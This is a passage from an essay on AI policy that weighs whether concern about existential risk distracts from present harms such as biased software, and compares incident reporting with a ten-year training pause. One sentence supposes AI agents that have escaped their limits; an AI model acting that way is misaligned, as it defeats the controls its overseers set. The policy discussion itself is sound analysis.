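Reading a headline in an experiment is brief exposure, however, and years of such news might have a different effect. The experiments also measured what people worry about, while many of the critics are concerned with what institutions do. A voter can worry about both biased software and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Testing the claim about institutions would mean following laws and research grants over several years.

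Some measures could address both present harms and existential risk. If companies had to report serious AI incidents, as Triolo thinks a hotline would require, regulators would learn about biased or careless systems as well as agents that had escaped their limits. A ten-year pause in training would do much less about present harms, because people could keep using existing models.
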